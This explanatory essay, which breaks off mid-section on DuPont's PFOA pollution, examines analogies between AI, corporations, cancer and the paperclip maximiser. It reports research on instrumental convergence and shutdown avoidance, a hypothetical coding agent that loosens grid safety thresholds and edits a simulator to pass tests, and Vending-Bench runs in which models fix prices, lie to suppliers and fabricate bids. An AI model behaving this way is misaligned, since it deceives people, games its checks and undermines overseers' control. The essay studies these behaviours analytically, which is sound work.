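# Corporations, cancers and paperclip maximisers: analogies for harmful growth in the AI risk debate

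## The comparisons, and how an argument from analogy works

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm as it becomes more capable, either because people misuse it or because it pursues things that people do not want. Much of the debate concerns machines more capable than any now in use, so participants rely heavily on comparisons with familiar things. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 such comparisons, among them AI as an alien, a brain, a new electricity and a pollutant. One group of comparisons involves things that expand at the expense of whatever is nearby. These can be called *growth-maximising systems*, meaning anything whose workings push it to expand, whether or not it has a mind or a plan.

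The most famous of these comparisons is to an imaginary machine, the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes a version that improves its own intelligence to serve that goal and, as a side effect, uses up resources that people need to survive.

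Corporations are real, and most readers have worked for one. In his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* (2017), the science-fiction writer Charles Stross compared them to artificial minds. In Boing Boing's summary (2017), corporations are "slow AIs" that show what happens when people build machines to optimise for one kind of growth above every moral consideration.

Unlike a single company, a market or a bureaucracy has nobody directing it. Competition can push every firm in an industry to expand or cut corners even though none of them intended that result, and a government department can add staff and rules for decades without anyone planning its final size.

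Cancer involves no mind. Tumour cells keep dividing when the body's signals would normally stop them, stimulate the growth of blood vessels that feed them, and can kill the patient whose body keeps them alive.

### Six terms

The debate uses a few words more narrowly than ordinary speech does. An *objective* is the quantity or outcome that a system's behaviour tends to increase. A navigation app that always picks the quickest route has time saved as its objective, even if the app doesn't want anything. It is also an *optimiser*, a system that searches for and chooses actions that raise its objective, because it compares routes and picks the quickest. If it sends a stream of cars down a quiet street, the noise and fumes that residents suffer are an *externality*, a harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

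A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and economists often treat profit as a proxy for usefulness to customers. A teacher whose pay depends on marks may drill students on past papers, raising their marks but not their understanding. This is an example of *misalignment*, a gap between what a system pursues and what the people it serves or affects want.

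In a *selection process*, some variants spread because they grow faster, and nobody chooses the result. Making a sourdough starter is an example. A baker mixes flour and water, and after a week or two of feeding, the microbes that multiply fastest in the paste have crowded out most of the others without the baker picking any of them.

Writers easily conflate selection processes with optimisers because both can produce something very good at growing. But a selection process gets past an obstacle only after many variants have failed and one happens to succeed, whereas an optimiser with a good enough model of the world can plan a way round the obstacle before meeting it. Anyone who argues from tumours to AI has to explain why the comparison holds despite this difference.

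### From source to target

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives roughly this form for an argument from analogy: the source S resembles the target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T has Q too, or something like it. The *source* is the familiar thing one reasons from, such as a corporation, and the *target* is the thing one reasons about, such as an AI. The conclusion never follows with certainty.

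Far too many bad arguments fit this form. John Norton gives two examples in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Dark depressions on the moon resembled seas, and lines on Mars resembled canals, but the moon has no water-filled seas and Mars has no canals. Counting resemblances does not help much, because any two things share countless irrelevant features.

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a better way to keep track of similarities and differences, building on terms that John Maynard Keynes had used in 1921. The *positive analogy* consists of the features that source and target share, the *negative analogy* of those they do not share, and the *neutral analogy* of those nobody has yet placed in either group. The standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, compares gas molecules with billiard balls. Both have mass (positive),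 but only billiard balls have colours (negative), and whether the two behave alike in some particular kind of collision may be an open question (neutral). A comparison is most useful for its open questions, because they give scientists something to investigate next. As scientists learn more, they can move neutral features into the positive or negative group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which fitted hydrogen well but then failed for atoms with more than one electron.

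Hesse also set two conditions for inferring that the target of an analogy shares a further feature of its source. The features already known to be shared must be causally connected, in the source, to the further feature, and the differences between source and target must not include anything essential to that connection. For example, heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid flows, so physicists inferred that its total quantity, like a fluid's, stays constant. By the middle of the nineteenth century James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work. Since the constant quantity was central to the theory of fluid flow, Hesse concluded that the analogy had failed, however many resemblances remained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these conditions are too strict as general rules, because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion being drawn.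 That seems right, and it makes the test more useful. The comparison between AI and corporations has to be judged separately for each conclusion drawn from it, rather than by whether AI is "really like" a corporation.

The cognitive scientist Dedre Gentner reached a related position by studying how people think. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, distinguish surface similarity from relational similarity. A dishwasher may look like a clothes dryer, but the two work quite differently. A bathtub looks nothing like the atmosphere, but it is a good guide to carbon dioxide levels because the same causal relation holds in both. The level rises as long as more is added than removed, and falls only when more is removed than added.

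People are worse at finding analogous cases than at using them. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to build a persuasive analogy for a situation that paralleled the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them drew on the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, but 30% did when only the underlying relations matched. So the comparisons that come to mind first in any debate, including the one about AI, depend a good deal on surface resemblance.

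Even a deep structural match does not guarantee that an analogy's conclusion is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes that thrive in Antarctica's frozen lakes, which lend some support to the idea of life on Mars. Present-day Mars is bitterly cold, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But ancient Mars is more likely to have supported life, because the Antarctic microbes survive *despite* the cold. Removing a similarity can strengthen the inference if the shared feature was holding the effect back. Companies likewise do damage despite courts, inspectors and employees who refuse to go along, so an AI free of all such restraints would resemble a company less but give more cause for worry.

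### A worked example

The common claim that corporations ignore harms that cost them nothing, so AI will too, is a slogan as it stands. To make it an argument, one has to explain why corporations ignore such harms, and then check whether each step of the explanation also holds for AI.

| What the argument needs | Corporation | AI system | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objective guides behaviour | Profit | Whatever goal or tendency training has produced | Shared, where the AI acts as an optimiser |
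| The harm does not count against the objective | Fumes that no law taxes or forbids | A side effect that training never penalised | Neutral: depends on the training |
| Avoiding the harm has a price | A filter costs money | The careful method is slower or scores lower | Shared in many tasks |
| Nothing else steps in | No inspector, boycott or manager with scruples | No monitor, rule or human check | Varies from case to case |

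In the premise about corporations, "tend to ignore" is the strongest wording the evidence supports. Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, points out that treating a company as a pure profit-maximiser is a simplification. The description fits a company better than it fits a person, but the people inside a company also want other things and sometimes act on them.

The second row of the table is the one that could defeat the argument. AI developers have some choice about what to reward in training and can penalise the harm, whereas a company's managers cannot simply declare that clean air counts as profit. If this works reliably, the causal chain is broken and the argument fails, however many other resemblances there are. If it does not, because the developers failed to foresee the harm or could not measure it, or because training produced a different tendency from the one they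 wanted, the conclusion follows for much the same reason as it does for companies.

Which of these is the case depends on how AI systems are trained, and we can't learn that from the history of corporations. The comparison is useful for deciding where to look. It also reveals a complication. Most developers of advanced AI are themselves companies, so whether they penalise a harm may depend on whether it hurts them too.

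### Illustration, hypothesis, evidence

An analogy that works well for one purpose may be useless for another. Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, distinguish three functions of analogy, which are didactic (illustrating an idea), heuristic (suggesting a hypothesis) and argumentative (serving as evidence for a belief).

Illustration is the least demanding use of an analogy. Nappo (2021) cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who compared the molecules of a gas to a swarm of bees. The comparison helps the reader picture the motion but doesn't imply that molecules are like bees in other ways. Someone can also use the paperclip maximiser to explain what "pursuing a goal without limit" means without claiming that any machine will behave that way.

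An analogy can suggest a hypothesis to test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was trying out synthetic compounds on mice and noticed that one of them, meperidine, made their tails curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The tail effect was a reason to run these tests, but not proof that the drug relieved pain. The corporate comparison can be used in the same way. It suggests giving an AI system a task in which the fastest method causes harm that isn't scored, and seeing which method the system uses.

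Philosophers disagree about whether an analogy can ever be evidence in its own right. In the Bayesian account, evidence confirms a claim by raising its probability. Hesse thought that some analogies could do this, provided the likeness lay in the things themselves and went beyond a shared abstract pattern. Paul Bartha thinks they cannot, because the facts that make up the analogy are already part of what we know, so pointing them out cannot change the probability of anything. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an analogy can at most justify starting from a probability that is not negligible.

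Neither view gives these comparisons much support. A neural network and a limited company have little in common except an abstract pattern, so even Hesse's standard would be hard to meet. By Bartha's standard, the record of corporations is a reason to take the hazard seriously and investigate it, but no more than that. This limit matters because writers can easily shift from using an analogy to explain something to using it to predict something. A writer may introduce the paperclip machine to explain a concept, treat its behaviour as a prediction a few pages later, and then call it only an illustration when somebody objects.

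### One comparison, three conclusions

People who dislike an analogy's conclusion can often adapt the analogy to support the opposite one. Gentner and Smith recount an online quarrel from 2002, after an American judge ordered Microsoft to include another company's software with Windows. One critic asked whether every six-pack of Coke should contain a can of Pepsi. A defender of the order replied that if Ford had a monopoly on cars, nobody would let it sell them only with Ford radios and tires. Both compared Microsoft to a familiar manufacturer, but only the defender's comparison included a monopoly.

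People also draw different conclusions from comparing corporations with AI. Miles starts from the claim that a corporation is a kind of misaligned superintelligence, meaning an agent more capable than any individual human and with goals that differ from humanity's, and then reports what people conclude from it. Some think corporations threaten human values and should be controlled much more tightly, or even abolished. Others reply that corporations have helped produce huge gains in wealth and well-being over a couple of centuries, with fairly minor side effects, so if this is what misaligned superintelligence does, AI is nothing to fear. Still others think societies have controlled companies well enough to benefit from them, and hope to learn from that how to control AI.

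The demand to restrain corporations reverses the analogy, with AI as the source and the corporation as the target. This is an odd way to argue, because we can observe what companies do. Someone can show that a chemical plant is poisoning a river without referring to a hypothetical superintelligence.

Even if corporations' side effects have been "fairly minor", which plenty of people would dispute, the reassuring reaction holds only if whatever kept them small would also work on an AI. The hope of learning from corporate governance depends on almost the same assumption, that methods which work on companies would also work on software. Miles doubts this, because a company is made of people and so does not surpass human abilities in all the ways an AI might. The view that AI needs no special worry and the opposing view that it needs careful control therefore depend on the same unexamined feature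 of corporations, which is what holds them back.

### Four questions

It helps, then, to put the same questions to every comparison before accepting anything that somebody draws from it.

The three cases differ in what, if anything, they pursue. The paperclip machine pursues a goal that its inventor stipulated, and a company pursues profit, more or less. A tumour's cells multiply, but it has no goal, so it can be said to pursue something only figuratively.

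The pursuit may come from a design, a training process, a set of incentives or a selection process. One such incentive is the share price. According to an account in Salon (2026), when a company stops growing, investors mark its shares down to a small fraction of their former value, because a share is a claim on future earnings. Executives paid in stock then lose money along with other shareholders. An AI has no share price, so anyone who expects it to expand as companies do must name something else that would make it expand.

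Limits on growth work without anyone deciding to impose them. A firm runs out of customers, and a tumour can outgrow its blood supply. These limits are the counteracting causes of the Antarctic example. If the target lacks a limit that the source has, the feared outcome may be more likely in the target than it ever was in the source.

Stopping harmful growth takes somebody who has the power to act, notices in time and has a reason to intervene. A court can dissolve a company and a surgeon can sometimes remove a tumour, but nobody has that kind of power over a market as a whole. With an AI, much depends on whether the people running it would foresee the harm and whether the system could interfere with their efforts to stop it.

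## One goal pursued without limit: the paperclip maximiser

Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in only a few lines in 2003. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and its top goal ends up being to make paperclips. The superintelligence turns first the Earth and then a growing part of space into paperclip factories. In the retelling in Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, the machine also resists any attempt to divert it from this goal.

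According to Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), which draws on an interview with Bostrom, the paperclip story would work with any explicit goal, provided the machine had become clever enough to invent its own technologies and build its own factories. The story rests on the large assumption that the machine has these abilities, and describes only what it would do with them. Bostrom's conclusion depends on two general claims, about which goals a clever machine could have and how it would pursue them.

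### Clever machines, stupid goals

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence, meaning skill at finding actions that achieve a goal, can go with almost any goal. It answers the objection that a machine clever enough to take over the Earth would realise that paperclips aren't worth it. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would be better than people at ethics, in so far as ethical questions have answers that reasoning can find, but knowing what people value does not make a system act on it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI might correctly predict that people would hate the result of its plan and carry on regardless, because it is searching for plans that score well on its objective and people's approval is not part of the score.

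Some people reject the orthogonality thesis outright, including Nick Land, a philosopher who influenced accelerationism, the view that technological and economic growth should speed up. But the thesis is modest. It implies that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

The other claim is that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued for this in 2008, and it is now called *instrumental convergence*. Turner retells an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which a machine's goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture. Without any ill will towards people, it turns the whole planet into computing hardware, because more hardware raises its chance of success and leaving any resources to people lowers it.

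Turner also proved a version of instrumental convergence in a standard mathematical model of decision-making, the Markov decision process, where an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If the four outcomes have different values, the best one requires staying on in three-quarters of the possible orderings. Turner's theorems extend this reasoning to a broad range of situations, in which an agent does best under most reward functions (rules for scoring states) by keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown.

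"Most" here refers to a count of possible goals. Developers don't pick goals at random, so the share that favour avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a trained system will have such a goal. Turner says that future systems will seek resources *if* the result holds for the kinds of agents people build. In the thesis, Turner also puts the chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, but this is a personal estimate that does not follow from the theorems.

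### Growth as a goal and growth as a means

Growth can be part of a system's final goal or a means to it. For the paperclip maximiser it is both, because its final goal is more paperclips and it builds factories to make them. Minsky's machine needs only one proof, so all of its growth is a means to that proof.

Giving such a system a smaller goal may not make it safe. Capping the goal at a million paperclips removes the reason to make more. But if the system maximises its *chance* of having made a million, it can still use more resources to count and check them, because another check can always bring that chance a little closer to certainty. To avoid this, the system would have to stop once the chance was good enough, or have a task in which extra resources made no difference, such as choosing a chess move within ten seconds.

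### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

The paperclip maximiser doesn't leave people enough to live on, though a machine could, in principle, gather a great many resources and still do so. Suppose that a system has 100 units of land to divide between output, x, and people's surroundings, y. Its objective counts only x, so it sets x to 100 and y to 0.

How bad this is depends on what people value. Suppose their welfare is √x + √y, so that each extra unit of either thing is worth less than the one before. The best split is half and half, which gives a welfare of 14.1. The system's choice gives 10, nearly 30% less. If welfare is instead ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, the returns still diminish, but ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero. This better describes something people can't live without, such as breathable air.

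| Output x | Surroundings y | Welfare if √x + √y | Welfare if ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | falls without limit |

A designer who started with only 10 units going to output would at first be pleased with this system, because welfare rises on either measure as output rises from 10 to 50. Beyond 50, welfare falls while the objective keeps improving, so a designer who watches only the objective will not notice the turning point.

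*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the paperclip maximiser argument. In its model, people care about several features of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every feature that the objective omits will be at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective. That would raise its score, so it would not have settled.

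That need not be a disaster, as the square-root example shows. Welfare is certain to fall below any given level only if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable; mathematically, for every level of welfare, the set of feasible states that reach it must be compact. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. Square-root welfare fails the second condition because the surroundings cannot fall below zero, and at that point the output is still worth 10. If people valued x + y instead, they would accept output in place of surroundings without limit, and leaving y out would not reduce their welfare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, with some technical provisos, are enough to rule out such unlimited substitution.

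"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they put only revenue and engagement into the objective because these are easier to measure. As the system optimises them, total welfare rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two of the four the designers choose. Objectives that don't sound commercial can also go wrong. The LessWrong Wiki describes a hypothetical machine that is meant to increase the number of smiles, as a proxy for happiness, and does so by reshaping every human face.

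One remedy in the paper is to make the robot leave the omitted features unchanged, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. Another is for people to keep revising the objective. In the model, this works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. Instrumental convergence is a reason to worry about interference, because a system that maximises its current objective will usually achieve less of that objective if somebody changes it.

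### Why incomplete objectives have mostly been harmless

All existing AI systems have objectives that leave something out, yet most have not ruined anything. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known examples of *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, are benign. They argue that the danger comes with competence. A robot acting at random will fall over and stay down, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world.

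In one thought experiment, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Then it edits the simulator so its code still passes the tests. The designers could correct either fault once they knew about it, but could not list every such fault in advance.

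Marklund and colleagues also calculate the minimum information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain. This is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes a designer would have to list before reaching one that the agent could bring about. For the coding agent, they suggest terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. These figures depend on the strong assumption that knowing whether one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether any other is. A second theorem allows for groups of equally valuable outcomes, but still treats the groups as unrelated to one another. Human preferences are far more orderly. Someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can guess that a blackout in the next city is bad too. If AI systems can learn to make such guesses reliably, designers may need to supply much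 less information.

The results apply to a fixed objective that scores outcomes, whereas training a system to imitate people scores the actions themselves. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent under the right constraints can be useful even when its objective is poor. Developers already apply constraints of this kind. When they train a language model with rewards, they often penalise it for straying far from the model they started with. Language models are therefore trained with a mixture of imitation, rewards and constraints, and experiments are needed to find out how much they behave like maximisers.

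### Language models that overshoot

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave each model four simple tasks and ran each task ten times, for 100 steps per run. At each step the model received a few numbers, including its latest reward, and chose how much to consume or harvest. Two of the tasks involved *homeostasis*, which means keeping a quantity near a target because too much is as bad as too little, as with body temperature.

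Both models could usually regulate one quantity. When they had to regulate two at once, both tended to push one far beyond its target, often after dozens of steps of sensible behaviour. In the most extreme run printed in the paper, GPT-4o mini was supposed to keep each quantity at 100. From step 31, it raised the amount of one quantity it consumed per step by 5 units nearly every time, from 15 to 325. That quantity finished 10,978 above its target, and the other finished 3 above.

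Another task offered two goods with diminishing returns, so collecting both was better than concentrating on one. In one run Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its harvest fairly evenly for a few steps, shifted towards one good, and from step 11 put all 10 units into it at each step. It ended with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance improved the results, but some runs still failed. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that a model usually did not recover once it had gone wrong, though other runs went well to the end.

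These failures resemble runaway optimisers, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose say, but only on the surface. The rewards in the homeostasis tasks went down as a quantity moved away from its target, and the models were given this information. A system that was maximising its reward would have stopped, so GPT-4o mini's behaviour at step 99 was not a case of pursuing its stated objective too well. In a later abstract for *BioBlue*, the researchers suggest that models come to copy the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions, although they can't yet explain why this leads to runaway behaviour only when there are several objectives. Copying would also account, more easily than greed would, for a result in another task, where GPT-4o mini fell into a repetitive cycle and harvested too little of a renewable resource.

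It is unclear how often this happened, because the paper prints selected runs and no overall failure rates. Both models were well behind the best systems of 2026. The experiment is good evidence that a model can understand a limit and later fail to keep to it, but weaker evidence that this failure comes from anything like the paperclip maximiser's single-minded planning.

### Running a vending machine for profit

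Planning is much easier to find in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI safety-testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. In the second version, Vending-Bench 2, each model starts with $500 and its score is an average over five runs, as Futurism reports. The instruction, which Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes, begins "Do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". Only the final balance counts, according to TechFeed, so honesty towards suppliers is in the same position as the surroundings y in the land example. (The models in an earlier version of the test often failed for a duller reason, such as forgetting their orders.)

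TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, made $8,017 in early 2026, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When Claude competed with other models at the same location, it formed a cartel to fix prices.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that this later model still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and that the company could find none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in them. Opus 4.8 also performed worse on the test. The behaviour returned in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, and that it falsely told a supplier another distributor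 had quoted less. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 and fabricated bids from suppliers in the process. It also competed directly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed reports that Sol came first in that contest with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000.

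Fable 5's plan to control a rival's supplies, which nobody had specifically asked for, is a small, clear case of seeking power as a means to something else. But the models had been told to do whatever it took, and TechRepublic notes that a simulation does not prove that Opus 5 would treat real suppliers the same way.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had a bank balance to maximise but went about it differently, so the objective alone does not determine how a model behaves. Something in the models themselves must also matter, most likely their training. That is encouraging for developers who want to train dishonesty out of their models. It is a concern that the better-behaved model made less money, but one such case can't show that its honesty was the reason.

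### Whether the story is only about our fears

Erik J. Larson objects in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, October 2026) that thought experiments like Bostrom's reveal less about AI than about our intuitions and fears. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes the same complaint about stories in which AI develops a will to survive, seizes resources and manipulates people. The age of the paperclip argument lends this objection some support. Salib and Goldstein note in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) that the argument's founding ideas date from when the most advanced machine learning did things like rank search results.

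Defenders reply that the story illustrates a claim and was never a forecast. The LessWrong Wiki explains that paperclips suit the purpose because nobody is likely to build a real paperclip maximiser, and because paperclips carry little emotional charge compared with curing cancer or winning wars. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) says Bostrom devised the story to expose our habit of imagining a superintelligence as a particularly clever maths nerd. Turner likewise doesn't treat two more elaborate scenarios as forecasts, calling them "implausibly specific" and saying they probably won't happen in detail.

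The reply is fair, but it doesn't support the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence. The sceptics' strongest doubts concern the weakest point of both, which is the step from the goals a machine could have to the goals that training actually produces. Neither fear nor the suspicion that other people are afraid helps in judging that step.

*Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the writer Nicholas Carr, who keeps the story but changes its subject. Carr reads it as a fable about the people who make AI, who are "madly harvesting the world's resources" to optimise a single thing. This is a claim about the present, so readers can check it against what the industry builds and spends. But Carr writes that "we" are doing this, which includes too many people. Most of us have no say in how many data centres are built, and the companies that do also have shareholders.

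## The corporation as a machine for profit

Companies leave behind accounts, court records and internal memos, so we can check whether they pursue profit in the way the paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips. People were comparing organisations with machines half a century before Bostrom wrote about paperclips.

### Three versions of the idea

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared corporations to decision-making machines in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He illustrated the danger of such machines with W. W. Jacobs's horror story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener thought a machine that could not learn would carry out instructions just as literally, while one that could learn would be more like a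 genie from a bottle and might not decide as its owner would have. He thought the same of "machines of flesh and blood", such as government bureaus, armies and corporations, which use people as "cogs and levers and rods".

This warning applies to anyone who delegates decisions to a machine or an organisation, because they get an answer to the question they asked, which may be the wrong one. It applies even to organisations that don't seek profit, such as armies.

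Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that corporations already meet a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent. He thinks they have no conscience because they cannot feel shame or guilt. A company that cares only about its shareholders' wealth will avoid breaking the law to the extent that punishment costs it money, and may treat fines as a business expense. Kuipers, a computer scientist, thinks the risk of robots taking over is very small. He uses ideas from AI to understand companies, not the other way round.

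Stross also doubts that humanlike AI is on its way. In the talk that made "slow AI" a popular phrase, he says each company has an overt goal, such as making beer or selling life insurance, and all companies share the implicit goal of generating revenue. A company that doesn't make money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Usually it makes money by pursuing its overt goal, but sometimes it tries to change its surroundings so that it makes money regardless.

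Elsewhere in the talk Stross says that Elon Musk's companies are built to maximise the return to shareholders, which is a different goal from maximising revenue. Suppose that a factory can sell *q* units a day at a price of 10 − *q* dollars, and that each unit costs $4 to make. Its profit, (6 − *q*)*q*, is highest at three units a day, when it earns $9 on sales of $21. Its revenue, (10 − *q*)*q*, is highest at five units, when it earns only $5 on sales of $25. If fumes rise in step with output, the factory pollutes two-thirds more when it maximises revenue than when it maximises profit. A company can avoid going bust without reaching either maximum, as long as it earns enough to keep going.

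### Does the law demand profit?

Many people believe that the law obliges companies to maximise profit, and they usually cite *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and wanted to spend the money on expansion and cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who were minority shareholders, sued him. In a passage that Kuipers quotes, the Michigan Supreme Court said that a company like Ford's exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". The court made the company pay a dividend but let Ford go ahead with the expansion.

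The law professor Lynn Stout argued that law schools should stop teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. She considered the court's famous statement that a corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit to be an aside, which the court did not need to resolve a dispute between a controlling shareholder and a minority. She also denied that American law requires shareholder primacy, the doctrine that directors must put shareholders' financial interests first.

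*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is harder to dismiss because it was decided in Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered. eBay bought 28.4% of the classified-advertising site craigslist in 2004, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. The other owners, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, ran the site largely as a free public service. To stop eBay from gaining control after their deaths, they adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes it ruinously expensive for an outsider to buy more than a set share of a company. The court cancelled the plan, ruling that directors cannot use one to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in *The eBay Decision*, 2010, by the law firm Skadden).

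The word "openly" matters because, according to the opinion on the Delaware Courts website, judges will not normally question a rational decision that higher wages or gifts to charity will eventually benefit shareholders. They apply a stricter test when directors are fending off a buyer, as Newmark and Buckmaster were. The judge even sketched an argument the two men had not seriously tried to make, that free advertisements attract the people New York estate agents pay to reach.

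In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court sided with the owners of a chain of craft shops who objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives through their employees' health insurance. The majority wrote that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. This conflicts less with the Craigslist case than it seems to, because the Court was applying a statute about religious freedom, and a single family owned the company, so there was no outside shareholder to complain, as there was at Craigslist.

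American law leaves directors a lot of room if they can connect their decisions to shareholders' long-term interests. Kuipers reads the law in much the same way. Directors' duty comes closest to maximisation when the sale of a company has become inevitable and the board must get the highest price. At other times, the pressure to pursue profit has to come from somewhere else, such as competition, the threat of a takeover or the way the company pays its managers.

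### What managers want

Managers have aims of their own. The Delaware Courts opinion quotes an earlier judge's list of emotions besides greed that can lead directors astray, including hatred, lust, envy, revenge, shame and pride. It concludes that Newmark and Buckmaster resented eBay for starting to compete with craigslist and adopted the poison pill partly to punish eBay.

Bonus targets can do as much damage as resentment. Suppose the head of a division will get a bonus if this year's profit reaches $10 million, and in November the division is on track for $9.8 million. The manager can secure the bonus by putting off $300,000 of maintenance, even if a breakdown next spring costs the company $1 million. If profit had already passed the level at which the bonus stops growing, the manager would have a reason to delay sales until January.

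Executives may also want to run a bigger company, because pay and prestige tend to rise with size, and some therefore pay too much for a rival. Revenue, Stross's candidate for the implicit goal, thus explains the behaviour of some companies better than profit does. Departments also compete for budgets and tend to pass on the information that helps their case. Shareholders try to correct these problems by paying executives in shares and options, but a share price is a proxy too, and an executive can sometimes raise it for long enough to sell their shares.

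A company can therefore be misaligned with its shareholders as well as with the public. Failing to maximise profit doesn't necessarily benefit anyone else, though. A company that neglects its machinery can harm the residents downwind as well as lose money for its shareholders.

### DuPont and the tap water

Companies may still come close enough to maximising profit for the comparison with AI to work. Economists disagree about how much harm profit maximisation does. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 30% of leading financial economists agreed that profit maximisation places significant costs on outsiders and 47% disagreed. The paper, first circulated in 2017, examines the chemical manufacturer DuPont in detail, using thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits against the company.

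From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA went into the Ohio River, the air and landfills, from which it seeped into wells. By the early 1960s the company's chief toxicologist had found that it enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s DuPont's staff also knew that it does not break down and that it builds up in human blood. In 1981 the company monitored the babies of seven workers who had been pregnant while working with PFOA. Two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit, but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

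Then employees quietly collected tap water from nearby homes and public fountains, and it contained PFOA. In May 1984 senior executives met to decide whether to stop using the chemical, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments wanted to stop. The executives chose to carry on as before, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

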